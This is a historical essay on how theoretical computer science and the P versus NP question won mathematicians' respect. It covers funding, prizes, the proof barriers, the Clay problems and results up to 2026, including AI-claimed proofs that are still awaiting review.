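The National Science Foundation, the main American government agency for basic research, began supporting theoretical work on computing soon after it was founded in 1950, at first through its division of mathematical sciences. According to the National Research Council, the Foundation set up an Office of Computing Activities in 1970 and began a separate programme for theory. Theorists no longer had to compete with mathematicians for grants, so their grants after 1970 are little evidence of what mathematicians thought of them.

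Thomas Keenan of the Foundation recalled that the field had "achieved the title 'computer science' without much science in it". He and his colleagues decided that a science had to have theory. They wanted more than a separate theory programme, so they also encouraged applicants for other computing grants to give their proposals a theoretical background. The Foundation was creating some of the demand for theory, partly to justify the field's name.

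Theory was cheap, which suited the Foundation because it mostly gave small grants to individual researchers. By 1980 it had paid for nearly 400 projects in the theory of computation. Military and space agencies rarely paid for theory directly, because they wanted better technology. Theory's share of the Foundation's budget for computing research fell from 20 per cent in 1973 to 7 per cent in 1996. The amount still grew slightly in real dollars, so the whole computing budget must have roughly tripled in real terms.

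### The congress and its prize

Invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians are better evidence, because mathematicians choose the speakers. Knuth received an early one, for the 1970 congress in Nice. By 1986, when it met in Berkeley, the congress had a section called Mathematical Aspects of Computer Science. Schönhage and the topologist Stephen Smale both discussed computational complexity that year in plenary lectures, which are addressed to the whole congress. Cook gave a plenary lecture in Kyoto in 1990.

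The International Mathematical Union, which is responsible for the congress, also created a prize for the mathematical side of computing, named after Rolf Nevanlinna, a Finnish analyst and former president of the Union. It restricted the prize to people under 40, as it does the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The first award is dated 1982, though martial law in Poland delayed the Warsaw congress until 1983.

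| Year | Winner | One of the winner's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | Robert Tarjan | With Hopcroft, a test of whether one can draw a graph without crossing edges, in time proportional to the number of vertices |
| 1986 | Leslie Valiant | A proof that counting the complete matchings in a graph is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, although Edmonds's algorithm finds one quickly |
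| 1990 | Alexander Razborov | The first strong lower bounds for circuits without "not" gates |
| 1994 | Avi Wigderson | With Oded Goldreich and Silvio Micali, a way to prove that an NP problem has a solution without revealing anything about the solution |
| 1998 | Peter Shor | A polynomial-time method for factoring whole numbers on a quantum computer |

Unlike the Turing Award, this prize came from mathematicians, so it counts as a sign of acceptance. It also kept computing slightly apart, so a mathematician could approve of the prize and still think of computing as a neighbouring subject. The Union could have honoured such work with the Fields Medal, but no theoretical computer scientist had received one by 2000.

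### Why failure helped

The P versus NP question became more famous during these years, although nobody came close to answering it. In the article of about 1969 that Mahoney quotes, Birkhoff had suggested how this might happen by comparing computing's problems with the Greek problems of trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring a circle with ruler and compass. The Greek problems had little technological importance, but he thought they had profoundly influenced number theory. He expected problems about optimization and complexity to do something similar for algebra.

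A problem may stay unsolved because people have not tried very hard, so long failure alone does not make it important. In *The Millennium Prize Problems*, edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, the historian Jeremy Gray describes a good problem as "one that defies existing methods" but whose solution promises a real advance. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that ruler and compass could not solve the Greek problems. Complexity theorists proved weaker results about P versus NP, called barriers, which show that certain kinds of proof cannot settle it.

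Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published the first barrier in 1975. Solovay was a set theorist in the same Berkeley department that had turned Cook down. Their result is about oracles, imaginary devices that determine in one step whether any given string belongs to a fixed set A. A program with an oracle can use it as often as its running time allows.

The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses a program D that imitates another program M and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose both programs can consult the oracle for A. Whenever M queries the oracle, D makes the same query and uses the answer to continue the imitation. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the theorem holds for every A. A proof relativizes if it still works after any oracle is added. In the 1970s nearly every known method for separating complexity classes relativized.

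Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first, A, encodes the answers to all problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program without the oracle can simulate a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine that uses A by trying the machine's guesses one after another, reusing the same memory, and calculating A's answers itself. This takes only polynomial memory, so A already encodes the answers to the machine's problem, and an ordinary polynomial-time program can solve it with one query to A.

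For the second oracle, call the set B and ask whether B contains any string of length n. A nondeterministic machine can guess the string and check it with one question. An ordinary program has to search. If it has time for n² questions and n is 20, it can ask about at most 400 of the 1,048,576 strings of 0s and 1s. We can build B to defeat every polynomial-time program in turn:

1. Take the next program and choose a length n longer than any string that came up earlier, and large enough that the program cannot ask about all 2<sup>n</sup> strings.
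2. Run the program and answer no whenever it asks about a string of length n or more.
3. If the program concludes that B has no string of length n, add one that it did not ask about. If it concludes that B has one, add none.

Each program is wrong about at least one length, so with this oracle P and NP differ.

A relativizing proof would still apply when programs have an oracle, so it can't show that P and NP are different, because they are equal with oracle A, or that they are equal, because they are different with B. Any solution therefore needs an argument that fails when programs have an oracle. Cook mentions one such argument, by Adi Shamir, in his official description of the problem, published by Carlson and colleagues. It turns logical formulas into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. One can then substitute numbers other than 0 and 1 for the variables,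 which makes no sense for an oracle that only answers questions about strings.

### Circuits and natural proofs

In the 1980s many theorists hoped to resolve P versus NP by studying circuits. A circuit takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them through "and", "or" and "not" gates into a single output. Any problem in P has circuits whose number of gates grows polynomially with n. A proof that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates would therefore show that P and NP are different.

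In 1949 Shannon proved by counting that almost every function of n inputs is hard, needing at least about 2<sup>n</sup>/n gates. With 20 inputs there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> functions. Describing a circuit of 10,000 gates means stating each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. That allows fewer than 2<sup>29</sup> possibilities per gate, and so fewer than 2<sup>290,000</sup> circuits, which can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions.

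But counting does not identify any specific hard function. When Cook wrote his description, the best lower bound proved for an explicitly given function was about 4n gates, or 80 gates for 20 inputs. He called the attempts to prove a bound that grows faster than a constant multiple of n a "total failure".

Researchers got better results with restricted circuits. In 1985 Razborov proved that circuits without "not" gates need more than polynomially many gates to recognize whether a graph contains a large clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. The clique problem is NP-complete, so this looked like great progress. But leaving out "not" gates can make an easy problem hard. Razborov also showed that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to recognize whether a graph has a complete matching, which Edmonds's algorithm does in polynomial time.

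Razborov and Steven Rudich then explained why the successful methods did not extend to general circuits. They presented their paper in 1994, and the journal version appeared in 1997. The existing proofs all used some property that separates hard functions from easy ones. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if its property meets three conditions:

- Someone who has the function's full table of 2<sup>n</sup> values can check for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.
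- A reasonable proportion of all functions have the property.
- No function with small circuits has it.

One successful proof showed that small circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which a gate may take any number of inputs, cannot compute whether the number of 1s in the input is even. For any such circuit, one can fix most of the inputs so that the output becomes constant, but whether the number of 1s is even remains undetermined until every input is fixed. The proof is natural because nearly all functions cannot be made constant in this way, and one can check this property from a function's table.

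Cryptographers, however, believe that some functions only look random. A small circuit computes such a function using a secret key, but nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish its table from one filled in by coin tosses. The key can be so much longer than n that even someone with time to examine the whole table could not break the scheme. A natural property would break it, because a random table would have the property reasonably often and a table from a small circuit would never have it.

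So if cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates in a general circuit. Some of their schemes rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Cook points out that such a proof would therefore lead to a faster factoring algorithm than any now known.

Only the second barrier depends on an unproved assumption. Neither shows that P versus NP is unsolvable. A proof could avoid the second barrier by using a property that hardly any functions have, or one that is very hard to check. Arguments like the one for the time hierarchy theorem are not natural in this sense, but they usually relativize. Few known methods avoid both barriers.

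Related questions are also open. Every problem that a machine can solve with logarithmic memory is in P, every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP can be solved with polynomial memory. The first of these four classes is known to be smaller than the last, so at least one class must be smaller than the next, but nobody has proved which. Cook notes that satisfiability might even have an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the input.

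Theorists nevertheless connected the missing lower bounds with other questions. Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson considered problems that a machine can solve in time 2<sup>cn</sup> for some constant c. They proved that if any of these problems needs circuits of exponential size, then polynomial-time programs can solve the same problems without coin tosses as with them. Valentine Kabanets observed that if none of these problems needs circuits that large, P and NP are different.

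The barrier results probably did much to make the failure to settle P versus NP respectable, because theorists could explain to outsiders, with proofs, which methods did not work and why. This is an inference from the mathematics, since there is no record of a mathematician changing their opinion of the field because of a barrier.

### Smale's translation

Smale was the most prominent mathematician to promote the problem. He had won the Fields Medal in 1966 for proving the Poincaré conjecture in five or more dimensions. In *Theory of Computation*, a lecture in Barcelona, Smale (1991) called P versus NP, then twenty years old, the most important new problem in mathematics of the second half of the century and, to him, the most beautiful.

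Smale also complained that Turing machines work with strings of symbols, whereas many of the oldest algorithms, such as Newton's method for solving equations, work with real numbers. Smale, Lenore Blum and Michael Shub defined a machine that treats each real number as a single object. It can do an arithmetic operation in one step and choose what to do next according to whether a number is at least zero.

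Marian Pour-El and Ramon Moore, who had rival theories, objected that no real computer can make that choice. If the digits of a number begin 0.0000, a computer that reads them one at a time may never determine whether a 1 comes later. Smale replied that his machine was an idealization, just as Newton had treated matter as continuous although it is made of atoms. He added that an algorithm for finding the roots of polynomials needs such choices. He had used algebraic topology to prove that the number of choices must grow with the degree of the polynomial, and Victor Vassiliev later showed that it grows in proportion to the degree. The objection is correct about real computers, but the theorems are just as interesting to a topologist.

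In the late 1990s Vladimir Arnold, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, asked some mathematicians to suggest great problems for the next century. Smale (1998) proposed 18 in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*. He considered three of them the greatest open problems in mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions, and P versus NP, which he called "a gift to mathematics from computer science".

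Smale thought it would help to make the gift look more like traditional mathematics, so he restated it in terms of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz. This theorem is about polynomials f<sub>1</sub>, ..., f<sub>k</sub> in several complex variables. They have no common zero exactly when there are polynomials g<sub>1</sub>, ..., g<sub>k</sub> such that

g<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + ... + g<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub> = 1.

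Smale conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether complex polynomials have a common zero. They have none if each can be multiplied by some polynomial so that the products add up to 1. For example, x and xy − 1 have no common zero, because y × x + (−1) × (xy − 1) = 1. The degrees needed for the multipliers, here y and −1, are bounded, so one can look for them by solving linear equations, but the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with the size of the input.

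If the variables and coefficients can only be 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, the corresponding conjecture is that P and NP are different. 3-satisfiability shows why. The clause "x or not y or z" fails only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, so it holds exactly when (1 − x)y(1 − z) = 0. A list of clauses becomes a list of polynomials, and values that satisfy all the clauses are a common zero. Karp suspected that the complex version was a very different problem from the original, but Smale later found that the complex conjecture is true if some NP problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even when the algorithm may toss coins and occasionally be wrong.

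Another problem on the list connects complexity with number theory. It concerns polynomials built from 1 and a variable t by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Ten steps of repeated squaring, for instance, give t<sup>1024</sup>. Since each step can double the degree, a polynomial built in k steps could in principle have as many as 2<sup>k</sup> zeros. Smale asked whether the number of distinct integer zeros is always at most some fixed power of k. He and Shub had proved that if it is, the complex conjecture is true.

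Von Neumann had feared in 1948 that a discrete theory would be cut off from the strongest parts of mathematics. Smale's versions of P versus NP gave topologists, algebraists and number theorists problems about computation in their own language. Smale also thought that algorithms might become as important a subject in the twenty-first century as geometric spaces had been in the twentieth. The Poincaré conjecture had helped make those spaces objects of study in their own right, and he believed the idea of a polynomial-time algorithm was having a similar effect on algorithms.

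His list was personal, however. One of his criteria was that he had worked on the problem himself, and he had spent years on the theory of computation. Several of the other 17 problems also concern algorithms. The list shows that one leading topologist had come to think of complexity as central to mathematics, which Cook could not have claimed in 1970, but it doesn't tell us how many other topologists agreed.

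### How the Clay board chose

Landon Clay, the Boston businessman who founded the Clay Mathematics Institute, first planned a foundation devoted to software, according to Jaffe's *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*. In April 1998 Clay asked Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, for his opinion of the plan. Jaffe replied that such a foundation would struggle to compete with large companies and suggested one for mathematics instead.

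The new institute's scientific board consisted of Jaffe, the mathematicians Alain Connes and Andrew Wiles, and the physicist Edward Witten. The board first planned to invite problems publicly, publish fifty of them and select up to twelve for special attention. Wiles warned that powerful mathematicians might try to undermine the project if they felt ignored. The board dropped the open competition, and its members asked only trusted colleagues for advice.

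In the autumn of 1999 each member of the board listed difficult and important questions that mathematicians had long failed to answer. As Jaffe remembers it, everyone included the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture. P versus NP was on several of the lists and seemed to be "in the air", but the board did not feel able to judge without help how relevant or difficult the problem was, or whether it was central to what experts were thinking about.

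After consulting people outside its membership, the board concluded that computer scientists considered P versus NP the most important open question in their field. The board also asked experts in mathematical logic, who regarded it as the outstanding open problem in logic. According to Jaffe, "these opinions assured P versus NP a place on our list". The board voted unanimously for the seven problems on 10 April 2000, and the institute announced them in Paris on 24 May. John Tate, a number theorist, presented P versus NP there along with the Riemann hypothesis.

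The board's members had heard of P versus NP and proposed it themselves, but their respect for it was partly second-hand, because they relied on specialists to tell them that it deserved its place on the list. Jaffe does not name the specialists, and he stresses that the list reflected personal taste and that another board would have chosen differently. The logicians' support mattered, and logicians had been among the first mathematicians to take computing seriously. Cook, whom the board asked to write the official description, thanked both Wigderson and the set theorist Hugh Woodin for help with it.

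Six days after the announcement, Shipman (2000), in *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems*, told an email list on the foundations of mathematics that nobody could seriously question the inclusion of P versus NP. He was less sure about two problems from geometry and number theory. He was pleased that P versus NP was first on the list, and Cook, in *The Importance of the P versus NP Question*, also points out that it came ahead of the Riemann hypothesis. The order probably means very little, because Jaffe's letter to the directors in April listed the problems alphabetically, with P versus NP fourth.

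### Did theorems earn the standing?

Computing also gained money, students, departments and practical importance between 1970 and 2000, and any of these could have improved its reputation. No one can completely separate the causes, but they should have left different evidence.

Funding and student demand poorly explain when mathematicians became interested in theoretical computer science. Theory's share of the Foundation's computing budget was shrinking while the congress was inviting more theorists. American universities awarded about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1971, about 42,000 in 1986 and about 25,000 in 1991. If mathematicians had been following student demand, their interest should have weakened around 1990, when Cook gave his plenary lecture. Grants and students did pay for the researchers who proved the theorems, so the theory would have grown more slowly without that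 money.

The field survived mathematicians' indifference because it had independent departments, which gave theorists time to build up a subject. Cook could leave Berkeley because Toronto had a computer science department that wanted him. But this independence doesn't explain why Smale wanted to work on the subject, since a department that does its own hiring has less need to impress mathematicians, and mathematicians have less reason to learn what it does.

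Practical use is a stronger rival explanation. Banks and internet companies protect transactions with codes that depend on the difficulty of factoring. If P equals NP, those codes can be broken, and Cook estimates that an algorithm for 3-satisfiability taking n² steps could factor a 200-digit number within minutes. The threat to these codes made the question easier to explain to the public. But compilers and operating systems were at least as useful, and no mathematician put a question about them on a list for the next century. P versus NP also mattered to mathematicians in particular because, as Gödel had seen in 1956, a fast enough algorithm could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Cook adds that this might include the other Clay problems.

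Theorems best explain how P versus NP won its standing among mathematicians, even though nobody has solved the problem itself. Cook, Karp and Levin's theorems showed that thousands of apparently separate questions were the same question, and later theorems showed why that question was so hard. Usefulness helped draw attention to the question, and public money and departments paid for most of the work.

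Even as mathematicians came to respect theory, computer scientists disagreed about how much of it they should do. In 1992 a National Research Council committee chaired by Hartmanis published *Computing the Future*. *Computing the Future* recommended that the field maintain its core research but also do more work on applications and on problems from other disciplines. Some researchers objected strongly because they feared that basic research would lose money and prestige to applied projects. They had reason to worry about money, since theory's share of the budget was already far below its 1973 level. But the committee had a good argument that important problems can come from applications, since NP-completeness had become famous largely through practical problems such as scheduling.

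## Computing results that settled mathematicians' questions, 2000 to 2026

Wigderson gave a plenary lecture on P versus NP at the 2006 congress in Madrid, six years after the Clay board chose the problem. In the accompanying paper, he wrote that it had become more prominent among mathematicians over the past decade, but that they still largely saw it as a computer science problem. He wanted to convince them that it concerned their own work, because a mathematician looking for a proof is searching for something that is easy to check once found.

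Luca Trevisan, a complexity theorist at Berkeley, was more hopeful. He predicted in *P, NP, and Mathematics* (2006), a post on his blog *in theory*, that Wigderson's lecture would be a turning point. He thought that younger mathematicians who preferred solving problems to building theories already saw complexity as a part of pure mathematics that they should know something about. Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal that summer, had asked him in Berkeley whether P ≠ NP would imply that some problems are hard on average, and what exactly Razborov and Rudich had proved. Trevisan then reported from Madrid, again on *in theory* (2006), that Tao had raised the question of whether coin tosses help polynomial-time algorithms in his own lecture. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 76* (2006), called Wigderson's lecture one of the highlights of the congress, although he had only read it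 and heard a repeat at Rutgers. But Tao and Zeilberger both work partly in combinatorics, which is close to computing, so their interest is weak evidence of what geometers or topologists thought.

P versus NP stayed open over the next twenty years, but people used ideas from computing to answer several questions that mathematicians had asked for reasons unrelated to computing.

### Testing for primes

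One of these questions goes back to Gauss, who wrote in 1801 that telling prime numbers from composite ones was among the most important and useful problems in arithmetic. He complained that the known methods would try the patience of even a practised calculator. Dividing a 100-digit number by every number up to its square root takes about 10<sup>50</sup> divisions. Testing whether a number is prime was also one of the three problems that Karp could not classify in 1972.

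In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, found a polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a number is prime. They started from Fermat's result that if N is prime, then a<sup>N</sup> − a is a multiple of N for every whole number a. But some composite numbers also have this property, and the smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

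Using a polynomial instead of a number closes this loophole. If N is prime, then

(X + a)<sup>N</sup> = X<sup>N</sup> + a,

provided we replace every coefficient by its remainder after division by N. For N = 5 and a = 1, the left side is X<sup>5</sup> + 5X<sup>4</sup> + 10X<sup>3</sup> + 10X<sup>2</sup> + 5X + 1, and all the middle terms vanish because their coefficients are multiples of 5. For N = 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and the 6 leaves a remainder of 2. A composite N always leaves some such term behind if a and N have no common factor. The trouble is that the expansion has N + 1 terms, which is hopeless for a number with 100 digits.

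Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena shortened the calculation by treating X<sup>r</sup> as 1 for a small number r, so that only r coefficients remain. This loses information, and they had to prove that it does not lose too much. Wigderson (2022), in *Interactions of computational complexity theory and mathematics*, gives a version of their theorem. With a small adjustment for small primes, it says that N is prime exactly when three things are true:

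- N is not a square, cube or higher power of a smaller number.
- N has no prime factor up to (log N)<sup>4</sup>, other than N itself.
- The equation above holds for all r and a below (log N)<sup>4</sup>, with X<sup>r</sup> counted as 1.

We can try the equation on 561 with a = 1 and r = 3. Since X<sup>3</sup> counts as 1, so does X<sup>561</sup>, and the right side is 2. Nine squarings and three other multiplications give the left side, which is 375X<sup>2</sup> + 375X + 374. The two sides differ, so 561 is composite. (The full test would have found the factor 3 first, since the equation is only needed for much larger numbers.)

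The test runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. For a 100-digit N, (log N)<sup>4</sup> is about 12 billion, so checking every pair r and a would mean checking more than 10<sup>20</sup> equations. The original algorithm needs only one well-chosen r. Even so, people who need large primes mostly use older randomized tests, including one that Rabin helped develop, because these are much faster and their chance of error can be made negligible.

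"PRIMES is in P" had little practical effect. It interested mathematicians because it gave a new characterization of the primes with a fairly elementary proof, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2004. The algorithm also owed something to complexity theory. Wigderson points out that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found it by removing the coin tosses from an earlier randomized test, and he and Impagliazzo had given reasons to think this is possible in general. Gauss had also asked for a fast way to factor composite numbers, which the theorem doesn't provide.

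### Lines in every direction

The primality question was about an algorithm, but Wigderson's paper also has examples from fields where nobody had asked for one. The paper is a chapter of his 2019 book *Mathematics and Computation*, revised for the 2022 congress.

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. In the plane such a set can have zero area, yet it must still be two-dimensional in a precise sense, and analysts wanted to know whether the same is true in higher dimensions. Thomas Wolff suggested a simpler version that replaces the real numbers with a finite number system of q elements, so that n-dimensional space has only q<sup>n</sup> points. He conjectured that a set containing a whole line in every direction must include at least a fixed fraction of these points, where the fraction depends only on n. Bourgain, Tao and others could prove only that such a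 set has at least about q<sup>4n/7</sup> points.

Computer scientists came to the same conjecture independently while studying how to turn weakly random data into nearly perfect random bits. One of them, Zeev Dvir, proved it. His argument is short enough to give here for the plane with q = 5, which has 25 points. Suppose a set with a line in every direction had fewer than 15 points.

1. A polynomial in x and y of degree at most 4 has 15 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero on the set imposes fewer than 15 linear conditions, so some polynomial P, not identically zero, satisfies them all.
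2. Along each line in the set, P becomes a polynomial in one variable with degree at most 4 and five zeros. All its coefficients must therefore be 0.
3. The leading coefficient along a line is the top-degree part of P evaluated at the line's direction. So this top-degree part is zero in every direction, and hence at all 25 points.
4. That is impossible, because a polynomial of degree at most 4 with a nonzero coefficient cannot be zero everywhere.

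The set therefore has at least 15 points. The same argument in n dimensions gives at least q<sup>n</sup>/n! points, which proves the conjecture. Larry Guth and Nets Katz later used related methods on a famous problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked a question about infinite-dimensional operators that came from Paul Dirac's work on quantum measurement. It is equivalent to several finite problems. One starts with a square matrix that has zeros on its diagonal and never lengthens a vector. The task is to split its rows and the matching columns into k groups so that each group's block shrinks every vector by at least a chosen factor, with k depending only on that factor and not on the size of the matrix.

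Adam Marcus, Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava proved that this is always possible. Spielman's work on programming problems led him to the proof. He and Teng, who had introduced smoothed analysis together, wanted to solve certain large systems of linear equations quickly, so they replaced a dense network with a sparse one that behaves almost identically. Better ways of doing this gave a new proof of a known theorem in operator theory that was close to Kadison and Singer's question.

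### What entangled provers can prove

One surprising case began with the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time puts questions to provers who have unlimited computing power and may lie. If two provers cannot communicate, the verifier can compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects in separate rooms. In the 1990s theorists showed that such a verifier can check answers to problems that may need exponentially long written proofs.

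If the provers share entangled quantum particles, they still cannot send each other messages, but they can coordinate their answers better. In a standard example, the verifier sends each prover a random bit, x to one and y to the other, and each sends a bit back. The provers win if their replies differ when x = y = 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement, they can win in at most three of the four cases, or 75 per cent of the time, for instance by always replying 0. With entanglement, they can reach about 85 per cent.

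Entanglement helps lying provers coordinate, but it can also help the verifier, because provers who win close to 85 per cent of the time must be making almost exactly the prescribed measurements on an almost perfectly entangled pair. In January 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen built on this by making the provers use entanglement to generate the verifier's questions, so that a short game could replace a much longer one. By repeating this compression, they proved that a polynomial-time verifier can confirm, with high probability, that a given program eventually stops, however long the program runs. The class of problems such a verifier can check, called MIP\* (multiple interactive provers with entanglement), is therefore as large as it could be. The theorem is written MIP\* = RE, where RE is the class of problems whose yes answers some program can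 eventually confirm.

More precisely, there is an algorithm that turns any program into a game. Entangled provers can win the game with probability 1, or as close to 1 as we like, if the program stops, but at most half the time if it never stops. Given this algorithm, a short argument refutes a conjecture of Connes. Connes sat on the Clay board that chose P versus NP.

Entangled strategies can be defined in two ways. In the first, each prover has a separate quantum system. In the second, both provers act on one system, and the order in which they measure it must not affect the results. The second definition includes every strategy the first allows. A computer can search through larger and larger strategies of the first kind to find better lower bounds on the best chance of winning. A different calculation gives upper bounds that converge to the best chance under the second definition.

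Suppose the best chances under the two definitions were always equal. Then we could run both calculations side by side until the lower limit rose above a half or the upper limit fell below 1. One of these would eventually happen, and we would know whether the program stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so the two definitions must give different best chances for some game.

In 1976 Connes suggested that a large class of infinite algebras of operators, part of a theory that von Neumann founded, can be approximated by finite matrices. For any finite collection of operators in such an algebra, there should be matrices whose products have almost the same traces (the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries). Others later proved that if this were true, the two definitions of entanglement would always give the same best chance. Since the two can give different best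 chances, Connes's suggestion is false.

The first version of the proof relied on an earlier theorem that contained a mistake, and the five replaced that theorem later in 2020. Their result is much stronger evidence of computing's value to mathematicians than a prize or a journal paper. Specialists in operator algebras had worked on Connes's conjecture for four decades, mostly without any interest in computers, and the refutation depended on the halting problem. Von Neumann, who helped create the field of operator algebras, had feared that the theory of computing might be cut off from analysis, but here it settled a question in his own field.

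### The Abel Prize and Williams's theorem

In 2021 the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters gave the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to László Lovász and Wigderson. The committee cited their contributions to theoretical computer science and discrete mathematics, and "their leading role in shaping them into central fields of modern mathematics". The prize covers all of mathematics, whereas the one Wigderson won in 1994 is reserved for computing. Earlier Abel laureates include Singer and Tate.

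The committee discussed Wigderson's work on randomness and on proofs that reveal nothing beyond their conclusion. Lovász had helped devise a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use it to attack codes, and in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used it to refute the Mertens conjecture, a statement in number theory that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

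Progress on complexity theory's own central questions was much slower. In February 2025, Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made one of the few large advances. A Turing machine that runs for t steps may write on as many as t squares of its tape. In 1975 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Valiant showed that another machine can get the same answer with about t/log t squares, which remained the record for fifty years. Williams reduced the number to about √(t log t). For a run of 10<sup>12</sup> steps, ignoring constants, this is around 6 million squares instead of 25 billion.

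His method cuts the run into blocks of about √t steps. Within a block the machine can change only about √t squares, so the outcome of each block is a fairly short string that depends on the outcomes of a few earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree with about √t levels. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way requires storing an unfinished string for every level, which again takes about t squares.

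Williams avoided this with an algorithm by James Cook, Stephen Cook's son, and Ian Mertz. Their trick is to calculate in memory that is already full of other data. Suppose two registers hold unknown numbers u and v, and a program can add x to the first and y to the second, or subtract them again. Then

(u + x)(v + y) − (u + x)v − u(v + y) + uv = xy.

The program can therefore find xy by changing the registers and reading them four times, after which both registers hold their original values. This lets different levels of the tree share the same memory. However, the new computation may take exponentially longer than the old one.

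The theorem implies that some problems solvable with n cells of memory need nearly n<sup>2</sup> steps. Proving it with the square root replaced by every smaller power, such as t<sup>0.01</sup>, would show that polynomial memory is more powerful than polynomial time. Nobody knows how to do this, and such a proof would still leave P versus NP open, because NP lies between the class of problems solvable in polynomial time and the class solvable in polynomial memory.

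### Late 2026

Computing was a regular part of the congress by the time it met in Philadelphia in July 2026. Shayan Oveis Gharan of the University of Washington won the Abacus Medal, the new name of the Nevanlinna Prize (Simons Foundation, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*, 2026). He received it for taking the analysis of algorithms into the geometry of polynomials, the area Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava had drawn on (IMU, *Abacus Medal 2026*, 2026). His work on random sampling also settled the strongest form of Mason's conjecture, a problem in pure combinatorics.

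Oveis Gharan's best-known result is about the travelling salesman problem when no detour is shorter than the direct route. An algorithm from 1976 finds a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest possible length. In 2020 he, Anna Karlin and Nathan Klein reduced 1.5 by 10<sup>−36</sup>. If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, the guarantee would improve by less than a nanometre. Bill Gasarch explains in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result still mattered because some people had thought 1.5 was the best possible and had tried to prove it. The new algorithm showed that it is not.

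In 2025 an AI system contributed one step to a human proof, which Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, wrote about in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), he reports that by August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That autumn AI companies began to claim answers to some of complexity theory's main questions. P versus NP was not among them, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November.

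One of the ten was about entangled provers who play many copies of a game at once. Yuen, one of the five who proved MIP\* = RE, had worked on the problem since he was a student and had proved a weaker result in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed the new proof was correct because it had supposedly been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He said he would need time to digest the proof.

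Three later claims go to the centre of the subject:

| Claim | Announced | Machine check in Lean | Review by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Passed, for a slightly weaker time bound that is still enough | Under way, with no independent confirmation at the announcement |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, 23 November | Both companies published Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three separate checkers | None documented |
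| The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25 | OpenAI, 24 November | Covers a narrower statement than the paper | None announced |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables, and hundreds of papers assume it. OpenAI claims to have an algorithm that takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it would not show that P equals NP. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Anthropic also claims a refutation. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are organizing a review with Williams. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning not to take their participation as certification. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu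 exponenciálního času* explains the gap between the time bound in the paper and the one Lean checked.

VP versus VNP is Valiant's 1979 version of P versus NP for polynomials. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of a vast number of products, more than six billion for a 13 × 13 matrix. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) gives the new lower bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In Anthropic's bound, a circuit of additions and multiplications needs at least exp(c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup>) gates to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, for some positive constant c. This equals n to the power c(log n)<sup>1/3</sup>. The exponent grows without limit, though very slowly, so no polynomial number of gates is enough. OpenAI's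 bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

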